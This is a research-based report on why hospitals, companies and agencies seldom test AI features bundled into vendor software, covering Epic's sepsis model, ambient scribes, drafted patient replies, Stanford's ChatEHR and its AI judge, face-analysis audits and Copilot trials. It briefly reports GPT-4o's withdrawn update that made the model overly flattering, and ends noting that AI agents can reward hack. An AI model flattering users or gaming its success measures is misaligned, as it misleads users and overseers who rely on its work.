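Reviewers learn more from each draft if they agree on error categories beforehand. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot of an ambient scribe in which physicians reviewed 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. This design is practical for a hospital with little time, but the result depends on whether the reviewed notes resemble the others.

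Error rates also depend heavily on the unit counted. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports that, of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out something relevant. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. The second rate is almost thirty times lower, but it counts sentences rather than whole summaries. At that rate, if errors fall at random, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing at least one hallucination. A hospital comparing two vendors' figures should therefore ask whether each is per sentence or per document.

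Errors in the San Francisco summaries had an average potential harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three scored high enough to indicate possible permanent harm. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations in their study significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

### Counting edits

How much staff change each draft is the easiest measure to collect at scale, because software can count the changes. Epic told Healthcare Dive that it had tested and validated AI Charting extensively, and that it and its customers track how many changes clinicians make.

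*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports on 100 general medicine admissions for which physicians revised both AI-written and physician-written summaries towards the same quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. This is among the better evidence on EHR-based tools, because the reviewers were told to improve the text and the physician-written summaries provided a baseline for interpreting the edit count.

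In ordinary use, a low edit count could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it. A high count can also mislead. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 AI-drafted notes in which clinicians made 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, or about nine per note, but the total does not separate corrected doses from changes in wording made for style. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) warns in its instructions for classifying edits that clinicians may change a discharge summary only for style, or introduce new errors themselves.

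A test of AI scribes had a less favourable result than the discharge study. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) summarises the test, which compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians on the same five standardised visits. The AI notes scored lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as the main weaknesses. The clinicians may have taken more care than they would on a crowded clinic day. The study probably did not include Epic's AI Charting, which was released only two months before the study came out.

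### The workload

Each use needs a separate test, because a tool that drafts good discharge summaries may still write poor replies to patients. In 2025, hospitals with AI from their EHR vendor reported 2.48 more uses of AI than hospitals without it, and 1.16 more uses of generative AI specifically. If bundling is the cause, these hospitals need to assemble at least one more set of test cases and recruit one more group of clinicians.

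UC San Diego needed ten physicians and up to two months to collect comments on one tool, and two expert reviewers then had to sort them. The Savannah health system Diaz reported on was holding off on 50 Epic features. Testing them one at a time at UC San Diego's pace would take about eight years. The health system could test several at once or skip the harmless ones, but skipping any would require someone to decide first which ones are harmless.

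### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have studied AI-drafted replies to patient messages more than any other bundled generative tool. Epic began piloting them in April 2023, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. The AI drafts a reply from the patient's message and parts of the record, and a clinician can edit and send the draft or ignore it.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages, and the live studies were mainly in Epic. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* gives one reason to start outside the live system: early experiments inside it can put patient data at risk.

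In live use, clinicians did not use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one health system where staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another where the average clinician used 20%. At a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These figures give some indication of how staff judged the drafts, but they do not show how many drafts were wrong or how many of the wrong ones staff sent.

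The time savings were also uncertain. In a trial in which physicians gained access to the drafts at different times, those with access spent longer reading messages, took about as long to reply and sent longer replies. At the health system with 20% use, clinicians saved no measurable time but reported less exhaustion. NYU researchers found that replies were about 7%, or 20 seconds, faster, although TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing may cancel out the time saved.

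Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting an AI draft than writing a reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

In the most thorough local evaluation in Hu and colleagues' review, the team repeatedly revised the prompt. The team developed it on 116 patient messages, checked it on 200 more, and then had five physicians and five patient advisers judge drafts for 761 messages in live use. Physicians found 74% of the drafts helpful, and the share they were willing to send or edit rose significantly as the prompt improved. Because this team could change its prompt in response to the results, it had a much better reason to keep testing than UC San Diego, whose prompt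 was fixed.

### Stanford's decision to build its own

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole record from inside the EHR. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. An earlier in-house chatbot required staff to copy and paste from the record. Epic's tools were divided by role and task, so a pathologist, for example, could not use them to summarise a chart before reading a slide. The team also wanted to depend less on vendors and to evaluate the AI continuously.

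Stanford's method for testing fixed tasks resembles the validation of a predictive model. Clinicians label a set of real cases with the correct answers, and the team reruns that set whenever the underlying language model is updated or retired. Early pilots showed that each task needs testing, since two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable but only one-eighth of the shift summaries written for nurses were.

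A chat window is harder to test, because nobody can label answers to questions staff have not asked yet. Stanford uses a second AI model to check the summaries. Software splits each summary into short passages and finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. The second model then checks whether the record supports every relevant fact, and classifies unsupported claims as hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, or inaccuracies, which contradict it.

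In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, this method found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. The judge checks thousands of statements that no clinician would have time to check, but it checks only what the summary contains. A summary that left out a patient's cancer would pass, so the method misses omissions, the type of error that physicians at UC San Diego reported most. The judge can also be wrong, for instance if the search misses the passage that supports a claim.

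User feedback did not supply the missing evidence, because only about 5% of users rated any answers. Two-thirds of their ratings were positive. Shah and colleagues worry that staff will check the tool's answers less as they get used to it, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

When Stanford's executives approved the wider launch, they had seen similar error rates in the pilot, about 2.5 unsupported claims per summary. Approving it may have been sensible, since doctors' own summaries also contain mistakes. But Shah and colleagues give no error rate for doctors on the same task, and there is no agreed number of errors at which a hospital should refuse to launch.

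The language models behind ChatEHR's chat window cost Stanford about $1,500 a month. Staff cost more, since the project took about a year and a half and drew on the entire IT department. In 2025, 29% of hospitals with generative AI reported developing some of it themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think most of these hospitals had only adjusted a commercial model, for example by rewriting its prompt.

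## Why would a customer not test?

The best-documented reasons are that hospitals lack the staff to run tests and that vendors tell them too little about the models. Customers also often get bundled AI without deciding to buy it, and many executives trust their EHR vendor, but it is unclear how much either reduces testing. Other suggested causes, such as legal fears or a belief that other customers have already tested, are supported more by reasoning than by observation. Skipping a test can also be sensible if the test would cost the customer more than it would save.

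### No purchase, so no review

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an open online guide, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. Without an inventory, the committee depends on somebody telling it about each tool it should review. A department that wants to buy a product has to tell the committee, but when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the hospital already runs, telling the committee may be nobody's job.

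Health IT executives described this problem at a July 2026 meeting in Los Angeles. According to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), hospital committees see proposed clinical tools but miss the AI features that switch on inside finance software, personnel systems and dozens of other products already under contract. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, report a discussion in which ten leaders from six Minnesota health systems were unsure how much their AI governance should cover, because AI was spreading so quickly across their existing software.

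A hospital that reviews a model properly at the start can still end up running an untested version. *When is AI “just another innovation”?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) points out that vendors modify AI systems after customers adopt them. These updates don't require a new purchase.

The main objection is that a well-staffed hospital can make reviews a rule, even without a purchase to prompt them. UCI Health in California runs an internal "second pass" even on algorithms embedded in its EHR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* One panellist in Los Angeles thought the industry handled intake well, including for AI features added to products a hospital already owned. But neither account compares how often hospitals test AI they bought with how often they test AI that came in an update.

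### Free models, and payments for using them

A customer can also adopt a free model without a budget review. Epic has said it does not charge for its sepsis model, and for a time it paid some hospitals that used predictive models.

The payments became widely known in July 2021, when Casey Ross of the health news site STAT published an investigation of Epic's algorithms, which then numbered 20. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, employees of several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify the condition in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals reported benefits for patients after refining the model, which took at least a year.

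STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Under an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, told STAT that Epic had not published the criteria for the awards or explained how it calculated them. He also objected to Epic promoting its adoption rates if it was in effect paying for adoption.

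Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that save lives. Hospitals that joined had to use a sepsis prediction model, but it could be another vendor's or one they had built themselves. Epic also said sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after each introduced Epic's model. Becker's Hospital Review gives no details of how either measured this.

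The reply answers the charge that Epic paid hospitals to use its own sepsis model. In practice, though, the easiest way to qualify was probably to switch on the free model already connected to the hospital's records. The reported terms also rewarded hospitals for having a model, with no mention of showing that it worked. Suppose a hospital receives $300,000 a year from such a programme. If it tests its model and gets a poor result, it must find a replacement, keep using a model it knows is poor, or give up the money, a choice it can avoid by not testing.

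This makes the payments a plausible reason to avoid testing, but the reporting doesn't show that any hospital skipped a test because of them. A hospital could also have spent some of the money on testing.

### Trust in the vendor

Executives at hospitals that use Epic tend to judge its products more leniently than those of other companies. Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026), written for startup founders and investors, surveyed 112 senior executives at health systems with Epic. Of these, 71% said their organisation chose Epic's products whenever possible. Almost half (49%) required an outside vendor to show a significantly higher return or better outcomes than Epic, and another 29% required somewhat better results. Only 18% applied the same criteria to both.

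Of the same executives, 91% expressed complete or significant confidence that Epic's new AI products would match the best from outside the company. They were predicting what Epic would deliver, not judging the accuracy of the models they already had. They may also be unrepresentative, since 52% came from for-profit community systems, which make up a far smaller share of US hospitals.

Convenience explains part of the preference. When Redesign Health asked executives why they had chosen Epic over outside products, 50% cited easier integration and 48% said Epic's product was "good enough", according to HIT Consultant. Those who called it good enough may not have measured its performance.

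A customer may skip testing because it trusts the vendor. The host of This Week Health's *Unsanctioned AI Risk, Governance, and the Path Forward with Dr. Holly Urban* (2026) recalled a dinner at which a chief information officer said he was turning on all of Epic's AI tools by default because Epic was a trusted vendor. Clinicians at the table told him he couldn't do that. Another guest on the podcast thought lighter oversight might be reasonable for a partner the hospital already knew. This second-hand anecdote about one executive doesn't establish how common the practice is.

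Trusting a vendor is also different from trusting AI. In a 2025 survey of 101 health care executives, only 12% believed that current AI algorithms were robust enough to rely on, according to the American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* The strongest evidence against trust in the vendor as an explanation is that Epic's customers report more testing of predictive AI than other vendors' customers do. If trust in Epic reduces testing, something else about these hospitals increases it by more.

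### Staff and labelled data

Labelling past sepsis cases for a test takes skilled work. An analyst has to choose a definition of sepsis, find the cultures, antibiotics and organ failure scores in the records, work out when each patient first met the definition, and match those times to the model's scores. A doctor may then need to check the doubtful cases.

*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people at 13 academic medical centres, conducted between October 2022 and January 2023. Most of the centres, though relatively wealthy, did not have enough IT staff time to build models or evaluate a vendor's. One interviewee called funding the hardest part and described a team that had half of a statistician's time and some of the interviewee's and a colleague's.

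The interviewees expected smaller hospitals to test less. One said such hospitals "typically just take the vendor package". Another had heard a community hospital describe using its EHR's analytical tools "straight out of the box", with no local evaluation or adjustment. These are academics' impressions of hospitals other than their own, but they fit the national survey, in which independent hospitals reported much less testing than members of hospital systems.

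Published guidance is of limited help to these hospitals. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed frameworks for governing AI in health care and found that most assumed a large academic system with experts in data science, statistics, software integration and quality improvement. A small hospital that tried to follow one might give up, although it would still learn something useful from a simpler test.

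Costs continue after launch. One leader at the Los Angeles meeting said that radiology tools for flagging urgent scans had brought permanent training and compliance work that nobody had included in the business case. A speaker at a National Academies workshop described monitoring after launch, in slides, as "Dashboards no one has staff to act on". Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health said its IT workforce had grown from under 300 before it adopted Epic in 2013 to more than 1,000. That figure covers all IT work, so it is weak evidence of the cost of testing AI, but it shows how much a hospital may already be spending before it hires anyone to test.

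The shortage of staff is well documented, but it would also discourage tests of AI that a hospital bought separately. If the EHR stores the alerts, an analyst can count how many sepsis patients triggered one and how many alerts were false, without a research team. This count would miss subtler problems, such as alerts that come only after a doctor's orders, but it could reveal that the model misses two-thirds of cases. Large networks with analysts on staff can't easily blame cost for skipping it.

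### Too little information from the vendor

A hospital that knows which patients had sepsis can calculate sensitivity and PPV at the current threshold from a list of alerts. To calculate the AUROC or compare thresholds, it also needs the scores that were too low to trigger an alert. It needs the time of each score to tell whether an alert came before the doctor acted. To work out why a result is poor, it needs to know the model's inputs and how the vendor defined the outcome.

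Hospital leaders often report that vendors don't tell them enough. The Minnesota group said vendors often gave too little information for an informed decision about a particular tool. A health-system leader interviewed in *Executive Insights* struggled to get answers even to basic questions, such as how the vendor had trained the model and how the customer could monitor it locally. The leader said vendors wanted to protect trade secrets, might not have worked out how to supply the information, and had faced little market pressure to do so. The leader did not attribute the problem to bad faith.

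The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) also describes vendors' data governance and model integrity as difficult to verify, and its examples include language tools embedded in EHRs. According to Duke AI Health, researchers complained around the time of the STAT investigation that Epic's algorithms were hard to evaluate and improve because they were opaque.

Epic also controls the platform through which competing models reach a hospital's data. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan sepsis study, called Epic a "walled-garden app store" that also develops its own models, and argued that those models therefore deserved more scrutiny, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

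However, Singh and his colleagues at Michigan tested the first sepsis model using its scores and their own patients' records, as did several other groups. Secrecy seems to hinder explaining a failure more than detecting one. It still makes testing less worthwhile, because customers benefit more from testing when they can fix the problems they find.

### Why customers might not pay for a test that all of them could use

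A customer gains financially from a test if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the test finds a problem the customer can act on, L is the loss it avoids by acting, and C is the cost of the test.

In an invented example, 100 customers use the same bundled model. The model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, which would cost each customer $200,000 if nobody noticed it. A test that would find the fault is therefore worth $20,000 on average to each customer, but it costs $50,000. A customer that paid for the test alone would lose $30,000 on average, so no customer tests.

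If the fault is the same everywhere, though, one test would reveal it to all 100 customers. Together they would save $2 million, or 40 times the cost of the test. Only three customers need to split the cost to make the test worthwhile, since each would pay about $16,700 and save $20,000. But each would do better still if three others paid and shared the result, because it would save $20,000 and pay nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

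The example assumes that one hospital's result is equally useful to all the others, but the first sepsis model's accuracy varied widely even within a single hospital network. The table shows how the totals change under different assumptions.

| What happens | Total spent on testing | Average loss avoided, all customers |
|---|---|---|
| One customer tests and keeps the result private | $50,000 | $20,000 |
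| One customer tests, and the result is equally useful to all | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One customer tests, and the result is worth a tenth as much to the others | $50,000 | $218,000 |
| All 100 customers test separately | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One customer designs a test for $40,000, and all 100 run it for $10,000 each | $1,040,000 | $2,000,000 |

Even if the result is worth only a tenth as much elsewhere, one shared test still saves more than four times its cost. If it is worth nothing elsewhere, each customer would spend $50,000 to save $20,000, so skipping the test would be the right financial decision for all of them and there would be no free-rider problem.

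The option in the last row is probably the most realistic way for hospitals to share the work. One hospital's result may not apply at another, but other hospitals can adapt and reuse the definition of sepsis, the code that finds the cases and the method for excluding late alerts. Each hospital would then get its own result for less than the test saves.

Larger customers have more reason to test, because the avoided loss grows with the number of patients while the cost of a test barely does. If one owner ran ten of these hospitals, finding the fault would save it $200,000, and it would be willing to pay $50,000 for the test. This may partly explain why hospitals that belong to systems report more testing than independent hospitals, though system hospitals also tend to have more analysts.

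These sums count only the hospital's losses. Suppose the fault would also harm patients, and finding it at one hospital would prevent $40,000 of that harm on average. A test there would then prevent $60,000 of harm for $50,000, even if nobody else used the result. But the hospital would still decline, because only $20,000 of the harm prevented would be its own.

Free-riding alone doesn't explain why some customers test and publish their results. Academic researchers gain publications, grants and reputations from this work, which can make it worthwhile even when the test costs the hospital more than it saves. Community hospitals don't get these rewards, which fits the fact that nearly all published tests of Epic's models come from academic centres.

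Customers also pool their work. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point to Epic's user groups and several independent networks where hospitals exchange experience, and argue that these can reduce duplicated effort. The American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each one. It can spot trends sooner than any of them could from its own data.

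### The belief that somebody else has tested

Free-riding is rational only if somebody runs the test. A hospital may see that hundreds of others use a model and assume that at least a few tested it. If the others reason the same way, the model can become very popular without anybody testing it, and each new customer will make it look safer to the next.

Epic's first sepsis model had already reached hundreds of hospitals when the first test without an Epic author was published. A hospital that assumed such a widely used model had been thoroughly and independently tested would have been wrong, judging by the published evidence. Popularity is an even weaker sign of testing when customers are paid to adopt a model, since some may have switched it on partly for the money.

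This explanation of how customers think is still a guess. To check it, researchers would have to ask hospitals that ran no tests whether they had assumed other hospitals would, and whether they had looked for the results.

### Contracts and liability

A contract that stopped customers from publishing test results would make sharing impossible and leave them in the first row of the table, where a test costs more than it saves. Some database licences, for example, forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits how far vendors of certified health record systems can restrict what customers say about the systems' usability and security, or about their experience of using them.

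Epic's contracts, whatever their terms, did not prevent researchers at Michigan and elsewhere from publishing unfavourable results and naming the model. A smaller hospital without lawyers who specialise in such contracts might still hesitate to publish for fear of revealing trade secrets, but it could run the test for its own use.

Fear of liability could discourage customers from testing, because a test creates a record that could be used against them in a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital finds that its sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases and keeps using it while it looks for something better. If the model then misses a patient's sepsis and the patient dies, the family's lawyer may obtain the test report and argue that the hospital knew about the danger.

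Unclear liability could also encourage testing, because a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that a hospital was negligent if it never tested. In March 2026, the host of This Week Health said the courts had not yet settled how responsibility is divided between health systems and AI developers, but expected them to do so. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether a cautious hospital lawyer would see more risk in testing or in not testing.

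Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider liability protections for hospitals that share information about AI safety problems. Their proposal mainly concerns reporting and shared learning, so it is only indirect evidence that hospitals avoid testing for legal reasons.

It is also unclear who is responsible for testing. After the Michigan study, Epic said that organisations needed to validate and tune the model before using it. But one of the academic leaders interviewed in 2022 and 2023 said that their vendor did not necessarily require customers to evaluate whether a model had its intended clinical effect. Joyce and colleagues found that hospitals often had no one clearly accountable for individual AI tools, and recommended naming an internal owner for each tool, even if a vendor supplies it. Without an owner, the IT department and the clinicians may each assume that the other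 has checked the model.

### When relying on the vendor is reasonable

No hospital tests every function of its software, and the vendor often knows more than the customer does. Epic is developing a large medical model from 16 billion patient encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*. An executive whose health system is moving to Epic said, "You can only imagine the kind of accuracy you would get". A model trained on that much data may well be more accurate than anything a single hospital could build, and it could be less prone to learning one hospital's habits. But a hospital can't learn from the amount of training data whether it has connected an input to the wrong field, or which alert threshold its nurses can manage.

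Vendors can also be in the best position to test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from automated driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, knows how many miles its cars have driven, so researchers could compare its crash rate over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Public crash reports alone could not support that comparison because they omit mileage. Waymo has an interest in the result, but Lin and colleagues argue that this does not make such an evaluation invalid. They recommend publishing its definitions and assumptions, and having independent researchers repeat it where possible.

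A platform vendor could also make local tests cheaper by writing the testing software once for all its customers, as Epic has begun to do. In the invented example, if the vendor paid the $40,000 to design the test, each hospital could run it for $10,000 and save $20,000, so each would have a financial reason to test without waiting for the others. Bundling would then help solve the problem, provided the hospital had somebody to run the software and interpret the result.

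McCaney argued in Los Angeles that no health system could monitor all the AI entering through its vendors' products, and that hospitals would have to choose partners partly by who was monitoring the AI for them. That seems sensible for features whose mistakes are harmless or easy to see. A badly worded summary of a staff meeting is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the people who attended can correct it. Cases missed by a sepsis model are much more dangerous and harder to notice.

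A customer also needs a way to check whether it should rely on the vendor. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* warns that organisations that build relationships with suppliers but don't develop the capacity to evaluate AI will become dependent on those suppliers. The vendor's own accuracy figures are not enough, since outside studies have confirmed some of Epic's but not others.

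## What happens with cloud services, office software and public agencies?

Outside hospitals, there seems to be no survey comparable to the AHA's that shows how many companies, cities or government departments test the AI in their cloud accounts or office software. The closest is McKinsey's *The State of AI* (March 2025), in which 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use. Such reviews can catch errors, but they don't tell the organisation how often the AI makes them.

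The available cases resemble the hospital evidence in some ways. Some large customers have run careful tests, and some faults were found only when outside researchers looked. But the best-known customer tests were of AI that cost extra, so they provide little evidence about AI included at no extra charge.

### Face analysis in the cloud

A customer's program sends a photograph to a cloud face-analysis service and gets back an answer, such as the person's gender and a confidence score. The customer never has a copy of the model but can still test it by sending photographs with known answers and counting the errors. The service charges very little per photograph, so most of the cost of testing comes from collecting and labelling a suitable set.

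For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and used them to test gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The services classified 88% to 94% of the photographs correctly overall. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

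Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, this time including Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Service | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

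The three companies named in the first audit had improved a great deal, while the other two had gaps about as large as the first three had a year earlier. This suggests that public criticism sped up the repairs, although five companies are too few to rule out other causes. Amazon objected that the audit tested gender classification rather than the face matching that police departments used.

IBM's figure also shows why a vendor's own test may not be enough. When *Gender Shades* came out, IBM said its new version had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on similar photographs. The second audit found 17%. The photographs and settings differed, so the numbers may both be correct, but a customer who had read only IBM's would have expected far fewer errors than the audit found.

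Anyone could buy these services, and any customer could have found the gap with a few hundred labelled photographs. None seems to have reported it before the researchers did. Some may have tested privately, or used photographs mostly of lighter-skinned people, which would have hidden the gap.

### A hosted model can change after the test

A vendor can change a model that runs on its own computers without the customer installing anything. The customer's program sends the same kind of photograph or text to the same address as before, but a different model processes it.

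The *HAPI* dataset (2022) makes such changes visible. It holds about 1.76 million predictions for tasks such as tagging images and recognising speech, made between 2020 and 2022 by commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. The inputs came from standard benchmark datasets. Each benchmark has predictions from three services in each of the three years, according to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which reuses part of the data. Because the inputs stayed the same, any difference between years must come from a change in the service.

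Several services became less accurate on particular benchmarks. *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022), an earlier analysis by the same research group, found significant shifts between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 service-dataset pairs. A customer who tested once in 2020 therefore had a fair chance of relying on an outdated result a year later.

*HAPI* also found services whose overall accuracy held steady while their errors moved from one type of input to another. Suppose an insurer tests a service on 500 typed and 500 handwritten forms, and it misreads 30 typed and 70 handwritten forms. Two years later it misreads 10 typed and 90 handwritten forms. The total is still 100 errors in 1,000 forms, so the insurer will see no change if it tracks only the total, even though customers who write by hand now get worse service.

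Language models can change in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from extra formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, and critics fairly pointed out that the model had not become worse at programming. But a customer's software would have broken if it ran the code automatically.

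Vendors test new versions before release, but their tests sometimes miss problems. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that the results of its automated tests and its trial with a sample of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

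Programmers who use a cloud account can usually delay a model change by requesting a fixed, dated version, but vendors retire old versions. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud has described three settings: move to the new default version when Microsoft changes it, move only when the current version retires, or never move automatically. A customer that picks the last setting keeps the model it tested, but its application stops working on the retirement date unless somebody has chosen a replacement.

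A retirement date could prompt more testing, since somebody has to make a decision by then. A customer that has kept its test cases can run them on the replacement in an afternoon, as Stanford does when the models behind ChatEHR change. A customer that tested by having staff try the tool for a few weeks has to start again. Cost need not be a great obstacle for simple classification tasks. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2022 paper describes a way to choose the most informative test cases. The method measured changes in a service with up to 90% fewer labelled examples than random sampling needed.

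Customers of finished products usually have less control. Someone who presses a button to summarise an email thread can't ask for last year's version of the model, and may have no way to know that the model has changed.

### AI in the office suite

Google and Microsoft both moved AI into existing office subscriptions in 2025. In January, Google added its Gemini features to the Business and Enterprise plans of Google Workspace, its office suite, and raised the plans' prices. Until then, Gemini had been an add-on costing $20 or more per user each month. A US company on the Business Standard plan that had decided the add-on wasn't worth buying now got Gemini anyway, and its monthly price rose from $12 to $14 per user.

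Microsoft bundled its AI assistant, Copilot, more fully for home users than for businesses. It added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, first in Australia and a few other countries in October 2024 and then worldwide in January 2025. Businesses still had to buy the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's emails and files, as a separate licence at a list price of $30 a month. But in September 2025 Microsoft began adding Copilot Chat, a more limited version, to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook for business subscribers at no extra charge.

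The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Microsoft in October 2025 over what the company had told roughly 2.7 million subscribers about the Australian roll-out. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, Microsoft raised the yearly price of a Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179 when it added Copilot. The ACCC alleges that two emails and a blog post led subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could in fact move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but Microsoft showed them that offer only after they had clicked "Cancel subscription".

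These are the regulator's allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on them yet. Microsoft apologised to subscribers in November 2025 and offered refunds to those who switched to the Classic plan. The case covers only home plans and does not concern accuracy. It is relevant here because customers who don't know they can decline an AI feature have no decision to make, and so less reason to find out whether the feature works. Business administrators can turn off Copilot features in settings, but they need to know that a feature has arrived.

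### Governments that did test Copilot

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024 and published its evaluation in August 2025. About 70% of participants had volunteered and the department chose the rest at random, which reduced the risk of hearing only from enthusiasts. It collected survey answers, usage data, interviews and diaries in which staff estimated how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it.

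Satisfaction was high, at 72%. The department also watched some staff do set tasks with Copilot, compared them with colleagues who did the tasks without it, and rated the results. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

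The Excel result contradicted the diaries, in which staff had reported saving time on data analysis. The observed tasks involved few people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the contradiction is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings. The Government Digital Service ran a much larger trial over the same three months, with 20,000 civil servants in several departments. Its headline finding, that Copilot saved 26 minutes a day, was based on users' own reports. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

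The evaluation also found that 22% of the staff who answered had noticed Copilot making something up, while 43% had not and the others were unsure or did not say. The 22% counts people who noticed an error, so it can't be turned into an error rate. Someone who never checked a summary against the original would probably be among the 43%.

In the Australian Treasury's smaller trial, 218 volunteers used Copilot over 14 weeks in 2024. The Australian Centre for Evaluation, a unit within the Treasury, evaluated the trial using surveys before and after, usage data and discussions with staff. The volunteers used Copilot less than they had expected to, and found it more helpful for simple work such as meeting notes and first drafts than for complex work. The Centre estimated that Copilot would pay for itself if a mid-level official saved 13 minutes a week. That is a small saving, but the trial had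 no comparison group and relied on staff's own accounts, so it could not establish whether they saved that much time.

Both departments studied whether Copilot was worth having, but only the British one measured the quality of any work. Neither tested Copilot on a large set of its own documents with known answers, which would be the closest equivalent to a hospital's local validation. Still, a department that learns Copilot makes spreadsheet analysis worse can warn its staff, whereas satisfaction scores alone would have led it to encourage that use.

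At list price, the full Copilot costs $360,000 a year for 1,000 staff, which gives a finance director reason to ask for a trial. Gemini and Copilot Chat come with no separate bill. If organisations tested the paid product but not the bundled ones, that would be good evidence that bundling reduces testing. No published figures allow this comparison.

### Which model the platform uses

A customer who tests an office assistant is also testing the language model it uses at the time. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and in September 2025 it also began offering Anthropic's models in parts of the product. A customer who tested Copilot in 2024 did not test Anthropic's models or the ones OpenAI has released since.

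The choice matters more now that platforms sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as moving files or updating records. An agent can cheat by finding a shortcut that satisfies whatever measures its success without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

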